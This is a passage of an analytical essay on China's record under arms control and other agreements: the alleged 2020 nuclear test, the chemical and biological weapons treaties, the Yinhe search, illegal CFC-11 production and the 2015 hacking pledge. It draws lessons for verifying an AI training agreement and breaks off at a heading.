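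China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, had by then cited Floyd's first statement to refute the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the statement could not refute it, because a network that can identify explosions above 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller or muffled one. The ministry's spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said the previous October that America would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so Washington had a motive to find a Chinese test. China's denial is also weak evidence, since Beijing denied the Silkworm sales too.

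### Why a very small test is hard to identify

At known test sites, seismologists can compare new signals with recordings of old tests. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that such comparisons might reveal explosions of a few tons or less, far below 500 tonnes. Seismologists would still have to determine what caused the signal, which is harder than detecting it.

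Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and mostly produces compressional waves (P-waves). In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and produces more shear waves (S-waves), which move the ground from side to side. A high ratio of P-waves to S-waves therefore suggests an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves in the June 2020 signal. But the ratio varies with direction, so an earthquake can look the same when only one station has good data. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

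Larger seismic events are much easier to identify. A magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 was large enough to be recorded across central Asia, and *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the recordings with those of past earthquakes and past tests. The event looked more like the earthquakes.

Kitov searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for waveforms similar to those of 76 past events in the region. The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the official bulletin listed only one for the three days. Most occurred during the same part of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. An analyst would still have to check these automatic detections, and Kitov doesn't identify any of them as a nuclear test. They show that small tremors are not unusual in the region.

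Satellite images haven't helped settle the testing allegation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nur taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But a government hiding a test would try to avoid visible changes, and China could have used another part of the site.

The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once the treaty is in force. China and the United States have both helped to prevent that by not ratifying it. According to Fine Day Radio, Yeaw has also complained that China refused to allow seismic instruments as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada.

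### Reaching a verdict

The public evidence fits a small nuclear test, but it also fits a small earthquake or some other explosion. The American claims about the alleged test's intended yield and the Chinese military's reasons for hiding it can't have come from seismology. The United States may have good intelligence on both, but it hasn't published any, and no other government had confirmed the allegation by 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

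How much such a signal should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal is three times as likely if China tested as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing it should triple the odds they give to a test. Someone who had put the chance of a test at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 1 to 3, or 25%. Someone who began at 50% should move to 75%. The two would still disagree after seeing the same recording, mostly because they started with different views of China.

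Someone who believes the testing allegation mainly because they distrust China can't then count it as further evidence that China would break an AI agreement. A Chinese state company's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan is much better evidence of broken promises, because the buyer and the goods are known.

The doubt also covers only part of the ban. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and it would very probably have caught an ordinary Chinese test above 500 tonnes. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help with improved designs. Such small tests would have some value to China, which the Pentagon believes is probably pursuing low-yield weapons, but less than full-scale tests would.

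An AI agreement would also have to either ban activity that inspectors can't detect or set a looser limit that they can verify. The test ban forbids even explosions that its sensors can't identify, which makes it strict but leads to disputes that nobody can settle. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the nuclear powers could instead permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. A cap on AI training could likewise be set at a size that inspectors could reliably detect, provided that smaller training runs brought little advantage.

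A cheat can also be caught years later, because the recordings remain. Kitov reprocessed data that were more than five years old. Rodgers and Bermudez think American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped Washington reinterpret the 2020 signal, which would explain why its language became much firmer. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off another underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Catching a nuclear test six years late may be tolerable, but catching a violation that late would be useless to the other side in an AI race where the lead is measured in months.

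### Refusing and cheating as evidence

Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to sign and cheat. If China did this habitually, nuclear limits would have been an obvious opportunity. It could have joined a treaty, benefited from American cuts and diplomatic credit, and hidden extra warheads in its large territory. Instead it has refused for years to join one, which has somewhat damaged its reputation. It seems more likely that China expects limits and inspections to constrain it.

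The refusals are modest evidence against the idea that China will sign anything because it doesn't feel bound by what it signs. They don't show that it would keep a promise nobody could check, because New START came with inspectors, and a government that planned to cheat would also avoid a treaty likely to expose it.

A sceptic can reply that China signs only agreements that require it to give up little. The Shenzhen declaration and the 2024 statement on human control fit this description, and the test ban partly does. China carried out ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, according to Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), and signed the ban only after finishing them. It has never ratified the ban, and the alleged violation involves small tests that it might still find useful.

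But China gave up something valuable when it stopped testing. By Liang's count it had carried out 45 tests by then, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand and so had far more data for the computer models that now replace testing. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that America's rivals would learn much more from renewed testing than America would. China has nonetheless gone thirty years without a confirmed nuclear test, while modernising and greatly enlarging its arsenal.

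The sceptic's reply holds up better on numerical limits, since China has accepted none. But it differs from Dodge and Hochberg's prediction, because a government that signs only undemanding promises would refuse a strict cap on AI training rather than sign it and cheat. This sceptic would struggle to explain a Chinese signature on a cap with intrusive inspections, unless Beijing thought it could fool the inspectors.

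## China under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which each ban a whole class of weapons. Foreign inspectors visit Chinese factories under the CWC, but the BWC has no inspectors. Because the same government made both promises, comparing its conduct under them gives a rough idea of how much verification matters.

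### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in April 1997, with China among its original members. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. These rules are hard to police because many ingredients of poison gas also have civilian uses, for instance in pesticides or ballpoint pen ink.

Each member therefore declares its past weapons programmes and the plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty from The Hague. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) explains that members must update their declarations every year with the plants' past and expected activities. OPCW inspectors visit declared sites and compare what they find with what the government reported.

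These *routine inspections* can't find a plant that a government has left off its list, so the treaty also lets a member request a *challenge inspection* when it suspects another of cheating. Challenge inspections come at short notice and can cover "any facility or location", according to a legal text on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian law.

The United States prefers to try diplomacy before requesting a challenge inspection, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024). The only steps the department lists under its concerns about China are talks.

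### What China declared and what inspectors have seen

When China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it admitted that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview*, China declared small production facilities that have since been verifiably destroyed. It also declared a defensive programme, which the treaty allows.

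According to a white paper posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and no other member had received more. The ministry's total had passed 726 by July 2025. Some of the non-industrial inspections concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops left behind in the Second World War.

The high total mostly reflects the size of China's chemical industry. China declared 1,347 facilities in 2016, 26% of the world total, according to its official report for that year, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. The 508 industrial inspections since 1997 average about 18 a year, so most declared plants see no inspector in a typical year. A plant manager who cheated would run some risk of discovery, but not a large one in any single year.

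The US State Department's view of China's declaration became more favourable between 2003 and 2011. In 2003 the department said China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile. Two years later it no longer had enough information to say whether the research programme was active. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had fully accounted for its past activities, and cited a spill of nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent, at a pharmaceutical factory. NTI reports that by 2011 the department had concluded that China's declaration of its historical programme was accurate.

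NTI doesn't explain why the department changed its assessment. Inspections may have helped, or American analysts may have reassessed weak intelligence. Either way, Washington publicly suspected a hidden stockpile and later judged the declaration accurate, which is a reason for some caution about current U.S. suspicions.

### The dispute over fentanyl and toxins

Since 2021 the United States has again declined to certify that China complies, for a different reason. Scientists at a Chinese military institute have expressed interest in military uses of *pharmaceutical-based agents*, drugs such as fentanyl that could incapacitate or kill people if sprayed as an aerosol. Other Chinese organisations have directed military research on animal venoms and marine toxins.

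The U.S. State Department says it "cannot certify" that China is complying with the treaty. This is a weaker finding than those on Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, all of which it certified as breaking the treaty. When American officials raised aerosolised fentanyl in November 2023, the Chinese side replied that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement.

In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement, one of the purposes for which the treaty permits toxic chemicals. China opposed the decision and said in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria that each country may choose its own methods of policing. China says it doesn't use the drug this way, but it defends a broad right to use toxic chemicals against rioters.

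Factory inspections can do little to resolve a disagreement over which purposes are allowed. An AI agreement that banned training "for military purposes" would have the same problem.

### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also requires members to destroy any weapons they had or turn them to peaceful use. The treaty has no verification system. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that this weakens detection and deterrence, because so much biology has military as well as medical uses.

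Members instead exchange information every year through *confidence-building measures*, which they set up in 1987. The exchange is a political commitment, and many members ignore it. In 2024, a little over 110 of the 186 members submitted anything. China has submitted information every year since 1989, five years after it joined the treaty.

The dispute is over whether these filings are complete. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) alleges that China ran an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It says China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia, and it names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao. China's filings have never mentioned the sites or admitted to any such programme.

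The department dates the production at those two sites to before 1972, when China had not yet promised to stop. China could have breached the biological weapons treaty only after joining it in 1984, and the department publishes no evidence about the programme's activities after that. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever dismantled the programme.

Its second complaint, about current work, is that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin and biotechnology research in 2024 that could have weapons uses, and that China's yearly filings omit research on marine toxins. It calls this a "concern", a word it reserves for cases where the facts or the law remain uncertain, whereas it uses "violation" for Russia and North Korea.

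These distinctions tend to be overlooked. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to the department, China's military was using artificial intelligence in this research, but the department had written that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools for such work.

China says it always fully and rigorously fulfils its obligations under the BWC and wants a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". That position requires little of it while no such protocol exists. The Washington Times (2021) reported that in 2020 Chinese officials failed to appear for a video meeting with the State Department about the department's concerns, citing technical problems. It was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused such a meeting.

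Neither government can prove its case. Research on treating toxin poisoning involves much the same work as developing a toxin weapon, and the two differ in purpose and quantity. To prove a violation, the United States would need documents, witnesses or access to the laboratories, and if its spies have supplied any such evidence, it can't show it without exposing the spies. China could open the two old sites to visitors, but they could not tell from an empty building what happened there in 1985 or whether other sites exist.

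American officials don't agree either. The Washington Times (2022) reported that two former State Department officials, Paula DeSutter and Thomas DiNanno, who later made the nuclear testing accusation, charged in 2021 that the Biden administration had left secret Chinese virus research out of that year's findings to play down Chinese violations. When the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell whether one administration understated the problem or its critics exaggerated it.

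### The Soviet biological programme

The best-known case of hidden cheating on an arms treaty is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union became a member in 1975 but kept an offensive biological weapons programme. The United States first formally reported Soviet non-compliance to Congress in January 1984. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed the programme in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

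That formal charge came after nine years. The admission came after 17, from a new government rather than through an inspection. Either delay would be far too long for an AI agreement.

The U.S. State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it. In its yearly filings, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. In 2024 Russia was still renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists had turned viruses into weapons.

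Opponents of an AI treaty are right that the Soviet Union, a great power, deliberately cheated on a major issue. But the treaty it had signed did not let anyone visit its laboratories. The case is a strong argument against an AI agreement that relies on promises and voluntary reports, but a much weaker one against an agreement with inspectors, which most serious proposals include.

Russia's record under the chemical treaty, which does have inspectors, is a better example for sceptics. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, according to the U.S. State Department, it tried to kill two people in Britain with Novichok, a nerve agent. The department concludes that Russia has an undeclared chemical weapons programme. If so, the inspectors correctly confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile but did not find the undeclared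 programme.

A poisoning takes so little nerve agent that a small laboratory can make enough, but any inspections proposed for AI data centres would be meant to find something much larger.

### The Yinhe incident

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused China of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. The CWC had opened for signature that January but did not take effect until 1997, so the two governments had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

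The *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, left China in mid-July. American intelligence reported that it carried thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two chemicals used to make poison gas. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst 2018) that his colleagues thought the report was "solid gold intelligence" and that it went to the president in his daily briefing.

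Tkacik said Washington faced a dilemma, because if it told Beijing what it knew, someone might get rid of the evidence. So American diplomats first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry only whether Chinese law forbade selling such a chemical abroad, and the ministry said it did. They waited until the ship had left Chinese ports to make the accusation.

China denied that the chemicals were aboard, and in early August it made the dispute public and accused the United States of bullying. American warships and aircraft followed the ship. Secretary of State Warren Christopher made a claim that would be hard to retract. The Independent's *US cargo threat* quotes him as saying, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship."

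American diplomats then spent days looking for a Gulf country that would let the ship dock. China at first refused an inspection but eventually agreed to one at Dammam, in Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials led the search of about 600 containers, with Chinese officials taking part and Americans observing (Los Angeles Times, *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy*, 1993). Tkacik said the container they had come for held "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff".

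In early September the State Department admitted that the search had found no trace of the chemicals. It called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. The Chinese shipping line demanded US$12.93 million in damages, according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*.

Some American officials still believed the original report. They told the Los Angeles Times that the crew must have secretly unloaded the chemicals or dumped them at sea (*No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). The shipping line called this "absolutely impossible". According to the Stanford University News Service, an analyst named Hua said the Chinese had taken the chemicals off the ship and assumed that the American agent would pass on the news. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, thought Washington had fallen into a trap. Tkacik, looking back, couldn't say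 whether it was a trap or bad luck.

Nobody has settled which account is true, but the damage to American credibility is clearer. Tkacik said that from then on Chinese officials answered American intelligence claims by pointing to the *Yinhe*. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried at the time that the incident would make everyone "super-cautious". The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* later suggested that the incident had made Washington reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence.

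The charge, if mistaken, gave Beijing a ready answer to other suspicions that were sound. China was helping Pakistan with missiles in the same years. By the following year, banned chemicals had been found on another ship carrying cargo from China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*.

The search worked fairly well. A third country led it, both sides watched, and the inspectors opened everything, so nobody could dispute what was on the ship in Dammam. But it took place weeks after the accusation, so the two sides could still argue about what had been on the ship in July. With a standing procedure, they would not have had to bargain over where to search and who should do it. The United States could also have tested its information without revealing its source, and without the secretary of state first staking his reputation on the result.

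An AI agreement would need this even more, because a company can delete files and stop a training run, removing the evidence in far less time than it takes to unload a ship. Inspectors would have to arrive quickly or rely on records the company couldn't alter.

### How far the chemical precedent reaches

China's record under the two treaties differs most clearly in what it has admitted about its old weapons programmes. It declared its chemical programme, the production facilities were destroyed under verification, and the United States eventually accepted the declaration. China has never admitted having a biological programme, and the US allegation that it had one is still unresolved more than 40 years after China joined the BWC.

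Inspections are one plausible reason. A government that expects inspectors takes a greater risk if it lies about its past, and inspections give it a way to prove that it has told the truth. But the law also differs, because the chemical treaty requires declarations and the biological filings are not compulsory. China may also have had less to hide in chemistry. Inspections have not ended American suspicion, and the United States now has concerns about Chinese toxin research under both treaties.

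By 2008, China had opened more than 1,700 chemical facilities to possible inspection, despite any risk to commercial secrets. Chemicals are a core part of the Chinese economy, so this is evidence against the idea that Beijing will never let foreigners check on its industry.

China's record under these treaties is weaker evidence about weapons that it might badly want. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) describes a general view that chemical weapons have little military utility. China gave up little by renouncing them, and it had its own reasons to want them banned because Japan had used gas against it. China has more to protect in nuclear weapons, and it has refused numerical limits on them and, according to the US government, closer monitoring of its test site.

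Chinese leaders probably see advanced AI as more like nuclear weapons than mustard gas. The hundreds of routine inspections also took place at sites China had declared, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond if inspectors asked at short notice to enter an undeclared military computing centre.

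## The banned ozone-destroying gas traced to eastern China

Between about 2013 and 2018, companies in eastern China made and used CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that China had agreed to stop producing by 2010. Nobody had declared their sites to the treaty's members. Foreign scientists noticed the gas in the air, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell back to their earlier level. Scientists could measure both the violation and its end, which nobody could do with the missile sales or the alleged nuclear test.

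Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China joined in 1991, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). Manufacturers used CFC-11, one of these chemicals, mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Governments report their own production, and the reported world total was close to zero from 2006.

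### How scientists noticed

Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so emissions were bound to continue after production stopped, but they should have shrunk every year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that they had grown.

Scientists work out global emissions from the amount of gas in the air. If *B* is that amount and τ is the average time a molecule survives, then emissions *E* are the yearly change in the amount plus the amount destroyed:

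*E* = d*B*/d*t* + *B*/τ

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime (τ) of about 57.5 years, so with no emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year. It fell by 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues used a somewhat fuller version of this calculation to estimate that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%.

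A change in the winds could also slow the decline by carrying less of the gas to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. The team's more detailed simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and the simulations reproduced that only when they included higher emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

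Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

### How they found the source

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When wind blows polluted air over a station, the CFC-11 concentration jumps above its usual level. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions on the ground would produce the recorded jumps.

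The scientists explained in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise. Most of the increase came from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's increase made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, an account by NOAA, the American agency where Montzka works.

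Nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions. The two stations give good information only about eastern China, where roughly a third of the country's people live. The remaining emissions could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries with no station nearby. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the air data also couldn't identify the industry responsible.

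On 25 June 2018, the UN's environment programme said that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had traced emissions to eight factories in China (UNEP 2018). EIA's full report described at least 18 companies using CFC-11 in foam. *Rising CFC-11 emissions a result of commercial use in China*, from the Australian trade association VASA, says the firms liked CFC-11 because it was cheap and made good foam. Factory owners told EIA that inspectors rarely came and that it was easy to hide the evidence when they did, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

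### Beijing's response

The environment ministry's first public answer was partly defensive. Its spokesman, Liu Youbin, promised "zero-tolerance" of the gas but added that China "always earnestly fulfills its obligations", according to China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*. Officials also denied that there was a regulatory vacuum. China had dismissed reports of its Silkworm missile sales as inventions, but officials did not do the same with the factory reports. The Chinese embassy in London said that inspectors had visited 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six (EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*). Inspectors had also found two illegal producers. Dialogue Earth places them in Henan and Liaoning, neither of which stood out in the air data.

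On 28 July the ministry called in the heads of environmental enforcement from 31 provinces, regions and cities (R744, *China to launch special ODS law enforcement campaign*). Local governments were to inspect companies in their own areas first, and the ministry would then cross-check their work and trace any banned material to its maker (Yoshimoto, 2018). By early September, inspectors had visited more than 1,100 companies and sealed suspect material at several (Hou, 2018, *Potential ozone-depleting substances found during company inspections*).

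Chinese authorities had been finding illegal producers for years. From 2010 to the middle of 2018, they handled 14 cases related to CFC-11, destroyed 84 tonnes of it and demolished the equipment that made it, according to China Daily. Cooling Post, a trade publication, reported that they also punished four companies for using the gas. The 84 tonnes were less than 1% of the extra CFC-11 that was entering the air in a single year.

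Beijing then tried to improve its enforcement. According to a document it submitted to UNEP, it had trained 370 local officers by September 2019, including in how to use portable equipment that detects the gas in foam. It also planned its own network of air-monitoring stations.

### The fall in emissions

In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes in one year, to 52 ± 10 thousand tonnes, which was about their average for 2008–2012. Measurements at the Korean and Japanese stations showed that annual emissions from eastern China fell by 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes between 2014–2017 and 2019, to slightly below their level before the rise.

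Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall in emissions. That range is wide, but it suggests companies elsewhere also stopped. Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and other countries was the likely cause. They rule out the pandemic because the fall came before it.

It is harder to judge how much the Chinese inspections helped, since the inspectors found so little. Many firms may have stopped because they feared a visit, and some may have stopped before the scandal. Emissions of two gases linked to CFC-11 production fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and early 2018. The ministry had also stressed strict controls in a document issued in January 2018, four months before Montzka and colleagues published their discovery.

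### How long it took

It is uncertain when the violation began, but global emissions started rising in about 2013, so the count in the table starts at the beginning of that year.

| Date | Event | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Montzka's team discusses the odd CFC-11 readings at conferences, without a firm explanation | 3 to 4 years |
| 16 May 2018 | The team publishes evidence of new production | 5 years 4 months |
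| 25 June 2018 | UNEP reports that investigators have traced the gas to Chinese factories | 5 years 6 months |
| 28 July 2018 | Beijing organises a national crackdown | 5 years 7 months |
| 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China | More than 6 years |
| End of 2019 | Emissions are back to their earlier level | At most 7 years |

Detection therefore took about five years and four months, roughly nine times the seven-month American lead in AI. Correction took at most another 19 months.

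Part of that delay was avoidable. The Gosan and Hateruma stations were measuring the air throughout, but few people had reason to search the data for a gas that governments said they no longer made. An AI agreement would presumably employ people to look for violations from the first day. The rest is harder to remove, because natural changes in the winds can hide a modest rise for several years. Anyone monitoring an AI agreement through an indirect signal, such as a country's electricity use, could face a similar wait between noticing an odd reading and having enough evidence for a convincing accusation.

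Progress was much faster once the evidence was out. Investigators identified factories within six weeks, and Beijing organised its campaign within eleven. It helped that the evidence was public. Two independent networks had measured the gas, other scientists could check the calculations, and no government had to protect a spy. Chinese officials could not dismiss the claim by citing the *Yinhe*, as they did with American intelligence.

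### Companies, local officials and Beijing

No evidence has emerged that the central government ordered or wanted the production, and its officials had been closing illegal plants since 2010. The firms saved money on foam, but the government had almost nothing to gain and could lose some of its standing in a treaty that had helped pay for its phase-out.

The scale of production makes it harder to believe that no official knew. Montzka and colleagues estimate that secret producers worldwide made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. When legal production in developing countries peaked in the late 1990s, those countries together reported less than 50,000 tonnes a year. Even if eastern China made only half of the secret total, this was a substantial industry, with suppliers, lorries and hundreds of customers.

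Local officials had reasons to ignore illegal CFC-11 production, since Beijing rewards them for economic growth and the factories brought jobs. During China's campaign against smog between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Shandong and Hebei under-reported pollution and disabled air monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The ministry's decision to cross-check local inspections in 2018 suggests that it expected similar behavior again. But there is no proof that particular officials protected CFC-11 producers, and some may have lacked the staff or equipment to find them.

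Dodge and Hochberg worry that Beijing would cheat deliberately. The CFC-11 case points to a different danger, that Beijing signs an agreement in good faith and companies break the rules anyway. Beijing failed to stop a banned industry for five years, then helped end it in little more than a year.

Beijing would have far fewer companies to watch under an AI agreement. But Chinese cities compete to attract AI companies and data centres, and a mayor would have much more reason to protect a famous AI company than a foam factory. Inspectors who relied on local paperwork could miss a training run even if Beijing wanted them to find it.

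A treaty would need a way to handle such cases without collapsing. The United States might abandon an agreement that Beijing was trying to keep if it treated every violation by a Chinese company as defection by the state. But if it accepted every claim about a rogue company, Beijing could hide a state project behind one, as it has long blamed private traders for missile sales. The better test is how the government responds to a warning. In the CFC-11 case, it admitted finding illegal plants, and foreign scientists could confirm from outside China that emissions had fallen. An AI agreement could require a comparable response within a few weeks, including access for inspectors.

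Stopping a violation doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal production left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, and this gas will leak out for decades. A company that trained a forbidden model could likewise keep a copy after the government shut down the project, so an AI agreement would have to deal with the trained model as well as the training.

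### Why the comparison flatters an AI agreement

China's record on ozone is good in some ways. Officials told Xinhua in September 2026 that the country had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the total for all developing countries. Official totals deserve some caution, though, because reported production of CFC-11 was almost zero when atmospheric measurements showed otherwise.

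In 2021–2022, eastern China was still emitting 7.6 ± 1.7 thousand tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11 that also damages the ozone layer, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. This leaves some doubt about compliance, but it isn't necessarily a violation, because the treaty allows factories to use the chemical to make other products, and some of it leaks.

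The CFC-11 violation was unusually easy to expose because the gas stays in the air for decades and drifts across borders, so scientists could detect it without China's permission. A hidden training run would leave other traces, such as heat, power demand and chip purchases, but scientists couldn't detect these by sampling the air in other countries.

The violation was also easy to give up. Manufacturers can make foam with other chemicals, and closing the illegal plants cost China a little money and did not weaken its military. Beijing would be giving up far more if it shut down a secret AI project that had put a Chinese company ahead of its American rivals.

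## The 2015 hacking pledge and the 2020 trade deal

China made two notable promises directly to the United States, with no treaty organisation to check them. In 2015 it promised not to hack American companies for commercial gain, and in 2020 it promised to buy far more American goods. The hacking fell sharply, but the decline began before the pledge, and by 2018 US officials were saying China was breaking it. China bought less than 60% of what it had promised in the trade deal.

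### What Xi and Obama agreed

Chinese hackers had been stealing trade secrets from American companies for years. *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, cites a commission's estimate that intellectual property theft of all kinds cost the American economy more than $300 billion a year and that China was responsible for 50 to 80% of it. Segal and Laskai caution that the effect of the hacking is hard to measure.

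On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" such theft by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The same sentence appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the two sides at least agreed on the text, unlike with the missile promises of the 1990s.

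The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. A government could still read another government's mail or steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for its own air force. Segal and Laskai note that even attacks on defence contractors, or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, might fall outside it. The Americans wanted it that way because they regarded spying for national security as something every state does. "We spy like hell on them, too," President Trump told reporters after his visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them*.

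The United States gave up very little in the 2015 pledge. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) explains that American agencies already had a policy against spying to help American companies, which Obama had codified in 2014. As the leader in many technologies, the United States had more to lose than to gain from commercial spying. China was catching up and had more to gain, so Beijing gave up more by making the promise, if it meant to keep it. The essay argues that Washington should now drop its own ban, which would mean abandoning the American side of the pledge.

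Neither side got a way to check whether the other was keeping the pledge. The two governments set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue, but the dialogue's job was to review how promptly and how well each side answered requests for help with hacking cases. It had no power to investigate whether a government was doing the stealing. The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama saying that the question now was whether actions would follow words, and that Xi had told him he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama reasonably accepted this, but it left Beijing free to blame private hackers, much as it had blamed private traders for missile exports.

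### The threat of sanctions

China made the pledge under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. Fortune (2015), citing the Washington Post, reported that by the end of August US officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals.

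Xi was about to make his first state visit to Washington, and sanctions would have spoiled it. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. By then Beijing had sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. After an all-night meeting the administration put the sanctions on hold, though Fortune noted that it could still impose them later. Obama made the same point with Xi standing beside him.

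### The fall in hacking

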